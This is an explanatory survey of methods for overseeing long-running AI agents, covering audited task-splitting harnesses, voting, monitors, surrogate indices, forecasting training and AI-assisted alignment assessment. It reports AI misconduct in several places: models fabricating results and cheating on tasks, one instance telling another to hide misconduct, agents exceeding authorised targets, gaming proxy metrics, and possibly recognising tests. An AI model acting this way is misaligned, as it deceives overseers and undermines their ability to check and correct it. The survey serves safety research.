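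Even with the tree, an expert needs tens of hours to grade one attempt, and writing each tree took several weeks. The researchers saved time by having an AI judge mark the leaves, and they compared its marks with those of human experts on a small set of attempts. A judge based on OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.83 on a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, and cost about $66 per attempt. People therefore spent their time writing the criteria and testing the judge, and they can reuse both for every later attempt at the same paper.

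Occasional mistakes by the judge do less harm here than in a proof or argument where every step must pass. The total score is an average over hundreds of leaves, so marks that are too generous partly cancel those that are too strict. The errors don't cancel if the judge is consistently too generous, for example if it accepts code that looks right but would not run.

In the original experiments, the best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0% on average. On three of the papers, people who had or were pursuing machine learning PhDs scored 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for OpenAI's o1. Current models are far more capable, so these scores are useful mainly as a record of early 2025.

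Criteria trees suit replication because the original paper already states what the results should be. For new research, someone could write the branches for code and execution in advance, but not the branch for results, because the correct findings aren't known yet.

### Splitting the work into audited subtasks

In many harnesses, one agent does the work, keeps track of progress and decides when it has finished, all within one growing record. If it wrongly believes that a step is complete, it builds the next steps on that belief. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LongHorizon-Harness*, separate these jobs:

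1. A manager keeps a list of requirements, files and established facts, and writes a contract for the next subtask. The contract states the goal, the criteria for accepting the work, what the agent must not change, and which earlier findings matter. The manager has no access to the computer itself.
2. An executor starts with an empty record, carries out the contract and writes a report. The harness then discards the rest of the executor's record.
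3. An auditor inspects the files, windows and logs without changing them, and decides whether the work meets the criteria. It sees the executor's report but not its reasoning.

The manager can mark a requirement as complete only if an audit supports it, whatever the executor reports. It then writes the next contract based on the audit's findings, so the division of the task develops as the work proceeds. Each round allows the executor at most 30 minutes, and the manager and auditor at most five minutes each. With a limit of 25 rounds, a task could last nearly 17 hours.

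One test required making a document's heading styles consistent through the menus of the word processor LibreOffice. An ordinary agent edited the underlying file directly, stopped once the headings looked right, and scored 0. With the new harness, the executor used the menus and the auditor then read the file to confirm that all 15 headings had the right style, and this attempt scored 0.89. In another test, an ordinary agent noticed that a dialog box had stopped responding but kept returning to it for more than 400 steps. The new harness recorded the failure and the evidence still missing, so later executors went straight to the missing parts.

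| Benchmark | Model | Tasks completed without the harness | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench (windows and command line) | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 51.8% | 80.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command line) | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 69.7% | 77.2% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (desktop work) | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 8.3% |
| OSWorld 2.0, 34 of the tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.6% | 35.3% |

The WeaveBench comparison is the most convincing because the model and the software that runs the executor were the same in both conditions. On OSWorld, the agents with the harness could also use the command line, while the published baselines worked through the screen one action at a time, so some of that gain may come from better tools. The Claude result is a difference of only five completed tasks, from seven to twelve.

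The harness helped most on long tasks with many connected parts that an agent had to inspect and revise. It helped less on short analytical tasks, since an auditor can detect a wrong answer but can't give the executor a skill it lacks. The weaker model, Qwen, used 2.3 times as many tokens on WeaveBench with the harness as without it. Claude Opus 4.7 used a third fewer on a set of 17 games, probably because it needed fewer repeated attempts.

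Newer models may need such a harness less. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, at roughly 40 minutes per task. That is higher than any score in these experiments, including the 66.9% that Claude with the harness scored on a more generous measure, which gives credit for partly finished tasks.

Contracts and audits could also help a human overseer, who could read a page of criteria and evidence instead of 400 actions. The experiments don't measure this, because an AI filled every role. The manager, executor and auditor were usually the same model, so the auditor may share the executor's misunderstandings. If the manager leaves a requirement out of a contract, the executor and auditor may overlook it too, even though they can see the original task.

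### Voting on a million small steps

Elliot Meyerson and colleagues took splitting to an extreme in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. A player moves the disks between three pegs, one at a time, and may never place a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has $2^{20} - 1 = 1{,}048{,}575$ moves.

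A fresh copy of a small language model chose each move. It saw the current position, the previous move and the general strategy, but nothing else. The system asked for the same move repeatedly until one answer was $k$ votes ahead of every other. If there are two candidate answers and each vote is independently right with probability $p$, then

$$P(\text{step is right}) = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}}$$

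Suppose each vote is right 99.8% of the time. Without voting, the error-accumulation formula from the introduction gives practically no chance of a million correct moves in a row. With a required lead of three votes, about eight steps in a billion go wrong, and the whole solution is right about 99% of the time. Most steps need only three votes, so voting takes about three times as much computation. The system completed the puzzle without an error. Besides voting, it discarded overlong or badly formatted answers, which tended to indicate confused reasoning.

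This is strong evidence that a long chain of steps need not fail, but the puzzle is unusually easy to split. The researchers supplied the strategy, each position contains everything needed for the next step, and there is only one right move. Votes are also easy to count when correct answers are identical. Two correct programs rarely match, so a system would first have to check whether they do the same thing. Voting also can't correct a mistake that most copies of the model make. An audit against written criteria can accept many different solutions, but its reliability is limited by the quality of the criteria and the auditor.

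### Dividing credit among the turns of a run

To train an agent on long tasks, a developer has to decide which of its actions deserve credit for the result. This is the credit assignment problem. A common method has the model attempt each question several times and gives every word in attempt $i$ the same credit:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

$R_i$ is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. When two of eight attempts succeed, each word in a successful attempt gets about $+1.62$ and each word in a failed one gets about $-0.54$. A failed attempt may contain a perfect search for the name of a film's director, but training discourages that search as much as the mistake that followed.

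*SCAD* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides the credit between planning and execution. One model does both. The planner either assigns a subtask or gives the final answer. The executor starts with only the question and the subtask, searches for information, and returns a report. The planner then decides what to do next.

The planner receives the ordinary credit for success or failure, plus credit from comparing attempts that reached the same point. Suppose eight attempts begin with the same subtask and get the same report. Four then look up the director, and three of those succeed. The other four look up the release year, and one succeeds. The average success rate from that point is 0.5, so before rescaling, the comparison gives $0.75 - 0.5 = +0.25$ for looking up the director and $-0.25$ for looking up the year.

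The executor shares the reward when an attempt succeeds but is not penalized when it fails. A stronger model, the teacher, also scores each word the executor writes by how much more or less likely the teacher would have been to write it than the executor was. A good search can therefore still receive a positive signal in a failed attempt.

The method averaged 46.1% accuracy on 11 collections of text questions, compared with 41.6% for the best alternative training method. Most of the improvement from the starting point of 39.9% came from the teacher's feedback on separate subtasks, which added 3.9 points. The planning comparison added 1.2 points and the different treatment of blame added 1.1.

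Two measurements help explain why the split was useful. In a test on 200 questions, the verdict on a subtask disagreed with the verdict on the final answer 26.49% of the time. Labeling each subtask by the final result would therefore have mislabeled about a quarter of them, although this comparison relied on reference answers supplied by an AI. The teacher also distinguished good work from bad more clearly when it saw only the subtask. After 24 interactions, its preference for a correct step over an incorrect one was about three times as strong with the subtask alone as with the whole history.

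These were small models answering search questions with known answers, so the results may not carry over to large programming projects. The method also can't credit the planner until the final result is known, so it doesn't shorten the wait for outcomes. Because later results affect the planner's reward, this training could still reward the multi-step hacks that MONA is designed to prevent.

Another risk of step-level feedback, as Chen, Wang and Qu point out, is that developers may train and evaluate agents with signals based on the same assumptions about what counts as progress. An agent trained to produce tidy intermediate reports would then do well on a test that rewards them, even if it had not become better at finishing the work.

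### Acceptable parts that combine badly

Even if every part is acceptable, the agent can still put the parts together badly. Mai, Kaczér and colleagues (2025), in *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*, give the example of an agent that has to book a restaurant for a group. It has three subtasks:

- ask a guest which restaurants they like
- find a restaurant that everyone likes
- book a table at a given restaurant

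An overseer could approve all three. A sensible agent asks all the guests, finds a restaurant they agree on and books one table. A badly designed agent books a table at every restaurant a guest mentions, then looks for one that suits everyone. If five guests each name four restaurants, with one in common and no other overlap, this makes at least 16 bookings. The harm comes from booking tables before finding a restaurant everyone likes. The group still ends up with a table at one, so a check of that requirement would pass as well.

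Mai and colleagues call the hope that good parts lead to a good whole "part-to-complete generalization". In the training method they propose, an AI with roughly human ability judges the parts, a program checks whether the whole is correct, and a more capable planner learns to split and recombine tasks. They suggest three ways to make good combinations more likely:

- Restrict how the planner may combine parts. A ban on loops inside other loops would rule out the bad booking program.
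- Avoid making the parts too small, because more of the difficult logic then ends up in the combination, where nobody judges it.
- Have the judge read a summary of the complete solution.

The second suggestion conflicts with the usual aim of making each part as quick to judge as possible. The third resembles the final check in the coffee business, but here the summary may also omit what went wrong. A ban on nested loops is crude, since many useful programs need them. None of the suggestions has experimental support in the paper, which presents the method as a plan for research. A contract could also forbid unnecessary bookings, if somebody thought of the problem in advance.

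### Reviewers who stop checking

A person can also supervise a long run by approving each important action. If an agent asks for approval every three minutes during an eight-hour run, it makes 160 requests. Judging them properly, at five minutes each, would take over 13 hours.

People facing this many requests tend to stop reading them closely. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) review evidence of this "approval fatigue" and of the shortcuts people adopt. Experienced developers, for instance, trust an agent's plan to describe what it will do, or assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. The GPT-5.6 runs illustrate why passing tests may not be enough.

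In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are to step in when it fails. Similarly, someone who has approved an agent's work for months without writing code may find it harder to recognise a subtle mistake.

If a developer also uses these approvals as training labels, the model learns to produce actions that tired people accept.

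Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, teaching them to recognise fatigue, having them keep up their own skills, and building pauses into the software where careful thought matters. They draw on research on automation, studies of AI use and users' accounts. Their review makes it plausible that fatigue reduces reviewers' accuracy, but doesn't establish how quickly it falls during a day of approvals or how much of it these remedies would restore.

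### Reports of work that an agent did not do

Reading an agent's report is quicker than checking its actions, but the report may be false. In its safety documentation for GPT-5.6, quoted by R&D World, OpenAI acknowledges cases of the model "cheating on tasks and fabricating research results". In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six further incidents in which models concealed mistakes and made up data. *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) describes these incidents and the company's plan for reporting such cases in future.

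In the coffee business, an agent could report that it had compared quotes from six roasters when it had contacted only two. An overseer judging the report would see thorough work, but an auditor with access to the agent's mailbox could count the replies. LongHorizon-Harness therefore treats an executor's report as an unverified claim and uses it only to find out where to look.

The auditor needs to be trustworthy. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to instruct another instance of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct. In an audited system, the executor writes a report for the auditor and could put similar instructions in it. It might help to use a different model as the auditor, or to show the auditor only the state of the computer.

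METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model's misbehaviour was so easy to see, because this suggests that OpenAI's monitoring works. It would be more worried if a later model showed much less misbehaviour, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. On one OpenAI test, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. GPT-6 Astra may behave better, but a test of behaviour alone can't rule out that it is better at recognising tests.

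### Which decisions people most need to see

If people can't check everything, a monitor could pick out the decisions that matter most. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, define these as consequential choices that an agent made without consulting the user. The agent must disclose a choice if it

- breaks an explicit instruction
- changes what the task means or what evidence counts
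- could cause a lot of rework or lead people to credit the wrong cause for a result
- would probably have led the user to choose differently.

Choices that carry less risk and are easier to reverse are worth disclosing, but less urgent.

Their benchmark, AgentMonBench, tests whether models can find such choices in software projects. The first part uses 100 real programming sessions in which the user later objected to something. The monitor sees only what happened before the objection. In one session, the agent was about to delete saved data while cleaning up, although the user wanted to keep it. The second part uses programs with changes that pass all the existing tests but contradict the documentation. For example, a program that should accept only exact answers now accepts similar ones, which changes the meaning of every score it produces. In the third part, the researchers removed requirements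 from the task description, and the monitor has to find the choices this left open.

The monitors missed a lot. On the real sessions, the best model scored 0.518 out of 1 for describing the right decision, and the best hit rate for relevant evidence was 61%. Averaged over three models, the hit rate fell from 67% on the shortest third of the sessions to 42% on the longest third. The models ran with reasoning off or set low, so monitors that reason for longer would probably do better.

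Organising the record before the monitor read it improved most of the scores. A program that uses no AI model groups each request with the actions and results that followed, links related groups, and keeps references to the original record. In the longest sessions, this raised the average hit rate by about 11 percentage points. A person who receives a warning can also follow the references to the evidence instead of searching the whole run.

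The researchers then added the monitor to Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, for five research tasks based on known failures. Codex disclosed the main problem in all five tasks with the monitor and in none without it. In one task, the agent had improved its score by training on examples derived from the test data. In another, a check of an online service had passed, but the monitor found that the program had only reread a saved response. Codex then told the user that nobody had yet verified the live connection.

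## Outcomes that arrive months or years later

An overseer judging the coffee business in week four cannot find out whether customers will renew in week 24, no matter how long they take. Researchers in medicine, economics and forecasting have the same problem. Some look for early signs that predict the outcome, and others practise on cases whose outcome is already known.

### Predicting an outcome from early indicators

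A cancer trial may record whether tumours shrink because it would take years to find out whether patients live longer. Statisticians call such a stand-in a surrogate. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several surrogates into a single prediction of the outcome, using two sets of data:

1. An experiment in which some people receive a treatment and others don't. The researchers know everyone's early indicators but not yet the outcome.
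2. Records of other people, which contain both the early indicators and the eventual outcome.

From the records, the researchers learn the surrogate index, which is the average outcome of people with given indicators:

$$\mu(s, x) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid S = s,\ X = x\,]$$

$Y$ is the outcome, $S$ the early indicators, and $X$ what was known about a person beforehand, such as their age. The researchers then calculate the index for everyone in the experiment. The estimated long-term effect is the average index among treated people minus the average among untreated people.

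This works if the experiment assigns the treatment at random and two other conditions hold. The first, surrogacy, is that treated and untreated people with the same indicators and background have the same outcomes. This requires that the treatment affect the outcome only through the indicators, and that no hidden factor influence both the indicators and the outcome. The second, comparability, is that the same indicators predict the same outcome in the records as in the experiment.

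Suppose the coffee company's records show that 80% of customers who choose their own blend in the first two weeks later renew, compared with 30% of those who don't. At present 40% choose a blend, so half of all customers renew. The company gives some new customers a tasting guide, and 60% of them choose a blend. The surrogate index puts the effect on renewals at

$$(0.60 - 0.40) \times (0.80 - 0.30) = 0.10$$

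or ten percentage points, and the company knows this after two weeks instead of 24. The estimate is right if the guide helps people find a coffee they like, and they then renew as often as other customers who chose a blend.

Now suppose the company pays customers $5 to choose a blend. Again 60% do so, and the index again shows a gain of ten points. But the additional customers pick a blend at random to get the money, and only 30% of them renew, the same share as without the payment, so the true effect is zero. Surrogacy fails because, among customers who chose a blend, 80% of those who weren't offered money renew but only 63% of those who were. If the company also recovers the cost by charging more for renewals, and this lowers the renewal rate by five points, the payment reduces renewals while the index still shows a gain.

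Statisticians call this last situation the surrogate paradox. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes a version that online companies could face, in which a change makes people use a service more at first but leaves fewer of them as customers later. Statisticians are developing methods that work despite some hidden factors, such as the one in *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026).

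### A test on a job-training programme

Athey and colleagues tested their method on GAIN, a Californian programme of the 1980s that helped people on welfare find work. In Riverside County, an experiment assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. Over the next nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points.

The researchers set the long-term results aside and tried to estimate this figure from the early ones. They built the index from data on the employment, earnings and welfare payments of 13,725 people in three other counties. For comparison, they also calculated the effect on employment up to that point and assumed it would continue.

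| Quarters of data | Effect on employment so far | Estimate from the surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

After a year and a half, the index was close to the nine-year result, while the effect measured up to then was nearly twice as large. Riverside urged people to take any job they could find, which produced big early gains that later shrank. The index accounted for this because records from the other counties showed how strongly early employment predicted later employment. Its margin of error was also 35% smaller than that of the nine-year result, because it excluded later ups and downs unrelated to the programme.

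The researchers had the full data, so they could also check the conditions. Surrogacy clearly failed with three or fewer quarters of indicators but roughly held with more. Comparability failed even with many quarters. With six, people in Riverside worked about one percentage point less than others with the same indicators. A uniform gap like this need not bias the estimate, because it affects treated and untreated people equally and cancels out.

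The estimate depends heavily on the surrogacy assumption. Without it, six quarters of data are consistent with any effect from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4 points.

Researchers also had to wait nine years for the records needed to build this index. The other counties ran their programmes at about the same time as Riverside, so nobody could have built it after six quarters. An index therefore saves time only on later programmes of the same type. For these, Athey and colleagues propose a public library of indices that researchers have tested against long-term results.

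Companies that test changes to their websites often use a cruder method, which estimates the long-term effect on a measure from the short-term effect on the same measure, perhaps multiplied by a conversion factor. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which collects lessons from industry, describes this short-term stand-in as an "autosurrogate". The middle column of the table is an autosurrogate with a factor of one.

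### An indicator that improved while patients died

People who have had a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly if their heart often produces extra, early beats. Drugs available in the 1980s could suppress these beats, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing them saved lives.

According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), doctors first gave the drugs to patients and monitored their hearts. The drugs suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of 2,309 patients, and only these patients were then randomly assigned to receive the drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on the drugs encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on the matching placebos (3.0%). The trial stopped using both drugs. The final count was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on the placebos, according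 to Journal Watch, a digest of medical research.

The drugs had worked in every patient in the comparison, as measured by the early indicator, extra heartbeats. Extra beats did predict death among patients in general. But the drugs evidently raised the risk of death in some other way, which their effect on the extra beats did not reveal. The doctors found this out only because they had a placebo group and waited to see who died.

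Bad results, too, should be applied only to comparable cases. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a recent review, argues that doctors extended the result too far, to patients with other heart conditions whom the trial had not included.

### Splitting a distant question into nearer ones

Some outcomes have no records to learn from, because nothing like them has happened. People can still judge which earlier events would make such an outcome more or less likely. For example, someone who wants to know whether climate change will kill or displace two billion people by 2100 could ask how warm the world will be in 2040.

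McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tested a way of finding nearer questions that would help forecast a distant one for the Forecasting Research Institute. Their distant question was whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate forecasts) and asked which events with at least a 10% chance of happening would change their minds most. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with exact rules for deciding what happened. In a conditional tree, each branch is one answer to a nearer question, and the distant outcome has a different probability on each branch.

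To measure how informative a question is, the researchers asked other forecasters how likely the nearer event $c$ was, and how likely the distant outcome $U$ would be if $c$ happened. The measure is the share of a person's uncertainty about $U$ that they expect the answer to remove:

$$\text{share} = 1 - \frac{P(c)\,H(P(U \mid c)) + P(\text{not } c)\,H(P(U \mid \text{not } c))}{H(P(U))}$$

where $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$. $H$ is zero when somebody is certain and largest at 50%.

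Suppose a forecaster thinks a disaster has a 10% chance of happening, and that a warning event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If the warning event happens, she will raise her disaster forecast to 30%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 5%. By the formula, learning whether the event happened would remove only about 14% of her uncertainty on average. The share is small even though the event would triple her estimate, because it probably won't happen, and its absence would lower her forecast by only five percentage points.

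The real questions did much worse than this. Eight superforecasters rated 13 questions from the interviews and ten popular AI questions from forecasting websites. Among the questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. But even the most informative of them removed only 3.55% of the uncertainty about the outcome 70 years later. It was about whether AI systems will be preventing many people from voting, moving freely or using their money by 2030.

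Questions with later deadlines can settle more, so the forecasters had to choose between an early answer and a more informative one. The best question the superforecasters rated has a 2050 deadline and removed 6.34%. A separate group of 11 experts, who were much more worried about AI, expected questions for 2030 to remove 0.63% on average and questions for 2050 to 2070 to remove 5.9%.

The groups were small and people disagreed widely. One strongly positive rating raised the score of the best 2030 question, and every question had at least one respondent who expected to learn almost nothing from it. The ratings also record only how people expect to change their minds. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking in 2030 whether people's views changed as they expected.

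Conditional trees have a further weakness for training an AI. They rely on human judgement to link early signs to the outcome, whereas the surrogate index estimates that link from data. A model's forecasts of the nearer events would get labels in 2030, but its view of how those events affect the year 2100 would not.

### Practising on questions that are already settled

Another approach doesn't require splitting the task. A language model learns from text up to a certain date, so developers can ask it to forecast events that happened after that date. They can grade the forecasts immediately against the known outcomes, without judging the model's reasoning.

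Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, had AI models turn about 248,000 news articles from June 2023 to April 2025 into questions. After filtering, they had about 52,000 training questions. A sample question that they made by the same method, from a later article, asks who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. The trained model gives an answer and the probability $q$ that it is right. One possible reward is

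$$1 - (1-q)^2 \ \text{if the answer is right}, \qquad -q^2 \ \text{if it is wrong}$$

This encourages honest probabilities, but it gives little reward for attempting hard questions. At $q = 0.05$, a right answer earns less than 0.1. A model trained on this reward alone answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. Adding a full point for every right answer reduced that to about 4%.

The final model answered 302 test questions about events between May and August 2025. It beat OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, a model about 15 times its size, on the score above, which measures accuracy and calibration. Its forecasts for events up to 2028 also contradicted one another less. A developer can check consistency without waiting until 2028, although consistent forecasts can all be wrong.

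Later work also trains models to look for the evidence. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 1,028 settled events from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on future events. The model searched news archives and made forecasts on several dates before each event, and each forecast was graded separately. Results were measured with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast probabilities and what happened, so lower is better. Training lowered the score from 0.731 to 0.626. Spreading the probability evenly over all answers would give 0.771. With only one forecast date per event, the score fell only to 0.668. Using several dates helped most with forecasts made more than two weeks ahead.

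In *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026), a small model trained on more than 2,100 Polymarket questions slightly beat Claude Opus 4.5, scoring 0.254 against 0.256 (lower is better) at about 5% of the cost. With only 265 questions in the comparison, the difference in scores could easily be chance, so the saving is the more meaningful result. The trained model still scored worse than the market's own traders.

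Training on outcomes can also distort probabilities. The credit formula that developers commonly use for agents divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, and Ye and colleagues prove that this division can push a model away from the right probability. Suppose an event has an 80% chance, and the model's attempts all give probabilities close to that. When the event happens, the attempts' scores differ only slightly, so dividing by the small standard deviation magnifies their effect on the model. When it doesn't happen, the scores differ about four times as much, and the division reduces their effect. By their formula, training then pulls the model towards 94% instead of 80%. Ye and colleagues left out the division, as *Future-as-Label* (2026) had done when training a model on settled events.

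### Answers that leak into the questions

Practice on old questions is useful only if the model can't see the answer, and this is hard to ensure. Chandak and colleagues found that more than 40% of the questions they had selected contained the answer word for word, even though they had told the AI that wrote the questions not to include it. An AI model rewrote or rejected most of these, and a simple text search removed the rest.

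Training on 30,000 questions with the leaks left in made the model worse at forecasting than it was before training, possibly because it learned to look for hints. Training on 10,000 fully filtered questions worked better than training on 30,000 with only the leaks removed.

Answers also leak through search. A search engine can restrict results to pages published before a certain date, but websites may have updated those pages since, and the engine may rank them by what later proved important. Chandak and colleagues therefore used fixed monthly copies of news sites, and only articles published at least a month before the answer.

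The model may also have learned about the event during its original training. Chandak and colleagues started from a model whose developers had not published its knowledge cutoff, and the model gave inconsistent dates when asked. Ye and colleagues used only events that took place after their model's release, so the model could not have learned about them in training, but this left a much shorter period to draw events from.

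### Why most settled questions are short

That period also limits how long-range the forecasts can be. If a model's knowledge ended twelve months ago, developers can set it one-week forecasts from almost any date in the past year, six-month forecasts only from the first half of that year, and no two-year forecasts. The forecast dates in Ye and colleagues' training data span only seven months, from August 2025 to February 2026.

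To give a model practice at ten-year forecasts, developers would have to train it only on text at least ten years old, so that it didn't already know the outcomes. The model would then know nothing about recent technology. Long forecasts also provide less independent evidence, because a single event can affect many of them. A thousand five-year forecasts made in 2018 all covered the COVID-19 pandemic, and a model that learned from them might learn mainly to expect another pandemic.

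There are also few past questions about things that are new. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that questions made from news reflect what newspapers cover, and prediction markets concentrate on subjects such as American politics and sport. A company launching an unfamiliar product will find little about similar products in either source.

Even a perfect collection of old questions would omit most of what a planner needs. An agent choosing a price needs to compare what happened at the price a business charged with what would have happened at other prices, and historical records contain only the first. Experiments like the one in Riverside provide such comparisons, but each can't finish until its outcome arrives.

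### When the indicator becomes the target

A company training an agent on six-month plans could get early labels from a surrogate index, a trained forecaster or an overseer's estimate of how useful an action will be. In each case, training rewards the agent for raising a prediction. Predictions that were accurate for ordinary plans may be wrong for the plans the agent learns to make.

Suppose the coffee agent can choose from 100 tactics. Ninety-five are honest improvements that raise both the index and renewals by two points. The other five are tricks, like paying customers to choose a blend, that raise the index by ten points and renewals by nothing. If the company tests the index on tactics picked at random, it looks reliable:

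| How the agent picks tactics | Average rise in the index | Average rise in renewals |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 2.4 points | 1.9 points |
| By the highest index, after training | 10 points | 0 points |

The records were accurate and nobody changed the index. The agent searched for cases where the index was wrong, because those had the highest scores. A good result on past data is therefore weak evidence that an index will stay accurate during training, and that evidence becomes weaker the harder the agent searches.

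Athey and colleagues describe a similar problem in advertising. If a company bases its index on informative adverts, where people who click tend to buy, the index will overrate clickbait, which attracts clicks from people with no interest in the product. They recommend adding indicators, such as the time people spend on the website. This makes the index harder to game, because one action has to raise several measures, but an agent that tries thousands of actions may still find one that does.

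An index can be useful when optimisation is milder. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared ways of choosing how to treat a company's customers to increase revenue over 18 months. Choosing by a surrogate index detectably improved on existing practice, but choosing by revenue in the first one to six months did not. However, the company was selecting among treatments that people had designed, none of them to exploit the index.

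A company can check an index by letting some plans run to the end and comparing the predictions with the actual renewals, ideally with a control group like the one in CAST. It can then update the index, much as fresh labels repair a reward model that an agent has learned to exploit. But these corrections have to wait for the renewals. In the coffee business, where early labels allow a round of training every three weeks, the agent would go through eight rounds before the first renewals showed that a tactic had improved the predictions without improving renewals. The company could train less between checks, but it would lose some of the time that the early labels saved.

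## Alignment research as a task to be split

The coffee company can let some plans run to the end, lose a little money on the bad ones and correct its index. An AI developer cannot safely use the same method to find out whether a new model would cause a catastrophe. Alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, is supposed to answer that question in advance. Some developers hope to have AI do most of this research, because human experts are few and slow. Someone then has to judge whether the research shows that the next model is safe, and splitting the task is one of the main proposals for doing so.

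### The verdict on the next model

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps check the next. Developers first satisfy themselves that Agent 0 is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). Agent 0 and human researchers then study Agent 1, Agent 1 helps study Agent 2, and people hand over more of the work each time. Every round ends with an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming. If the probability is high enough, the developers deploy that agent.

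Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute worry that even without sabotage, agents could produce convincing research that leads to a confident but mistaken assessment. They set aside the possibilities that the plan fails because agents sabotage the research or because nobody finds a way to make the next agent safe.

They trace such mistakes to fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. Fuzzy tasks lack the clear criteria for success of crisp tasks, like proving a theorem, although people may still judge them well. For example, few people could define what makes a photograph a picture of a bus, but nearly everyone can recognise one. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise if people's judgement of the results is systematically flawed. Adding reviewers may not help, since they can all make the same mistake.

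Part of alignment research is deciding how much a test reveals about a model's behaviour outside the test. Researchers can't directly measure whether a very capable model would turn against people, so they measure substitutes, such as its answers in honesty tests or the behaviour of weaker models deliberately trained to misbehave. They then have to judge how relevant these results are to the model they care about. Another part is combining many uncertain findings into one probability.

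In most of science, later results expose errors of judgement. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether. They gave up the idea after an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. The mistake lasted for decades but did little harm. In alignment, the decisive experiment would be to deploy the model and see what it does. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* calls tasks with this kind of test "unsafe to verify". The result might come quickly, but it could be the disaster that the assessment was supposed to prevent, and it might then be impossible to retrain the model.

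Human research contains errors of judgement, but Bowkis and colleagues expect those in research done by AI to be harder to find. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents also make mistakes that reviewers wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under study that it is being tested. If agents start to design the metrics that other agents try to optimize, a flaw in one metric will spread to all the research that uses it.

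### Parts that still need judgement

Bowkis and colleagues have two objections to existing ways of splitting the assessment, including debate. The first is that some parts are still fuzzy. For example, one subtask might be to decide how much an experiment on a small, deliberately deceptive model reveals about whether the next agent is scheming. Experts may disagree, and a wrong answer could invalidate any assessment that relies on the experiment. Iterated amplification, recursive reward modelling and debate all depend on one person being able to judge each leaf task correctly.

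Splitting still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole. Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how far this is true of alignment research.

Some parts of alignment research can probably be split. One reply to the paper came from someone who works on verifying AI systems that act in the physical world. Engineers in that field list the situations that matter, then measure how many of them the tests covered and whether the system behaved acceptably in each. This turns one large judgement into many small questions with fairly clear answers. The writer concedes that good coverage doesn't establish whether a test is relevant to alignment at all. Good coverage also doesn't help much if a model behaves differently because someone is measuring it.

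### Ten papers that share an assumption

The second objection applies even if people judge every part correctly. Suppose developers start out thinking that a new agent is as likely to be scheming as not, so the odds of danger are 1 to 1. They then receive ten research papers, each of which halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the odds become

$$\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \frac{1}{1024}$$

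and the probability of scheming is about 0.1%. But all ten papers may rest on one assumption, such as a particular theory of what drives an agent's behaviour. If they stand or fall together, they count as a single paper. The odds are then 1 to 2, and the probability of scheming is 33%. The assessment can be wrong by a factor of more than 300 without a mistake in any of the papers.

Most real cases lie somewhere between these two. Suppose the shared theory has a probability $d$ of being wrong, and that if it is wrong, every paper will be reassuring whether or not the agent is scheming. If the theory is right, a safe agent always produces a reassuring paper, and a scheming one does so half the time. After $n$ reassuring papers, the odds of scheming are

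$$d + \frac{1-d}{2^{n}}$$

| Chance that the shared theory is wrong | Probability of scheming after 10 papers | After 100 papers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | practically zero |
| 1% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 9.2% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 33.4% | 33.3% |

If there is any real doubt about the theory, the last ninety papers are almost worthless, however carefully people judged them, and one good test of the theory would be worth more.

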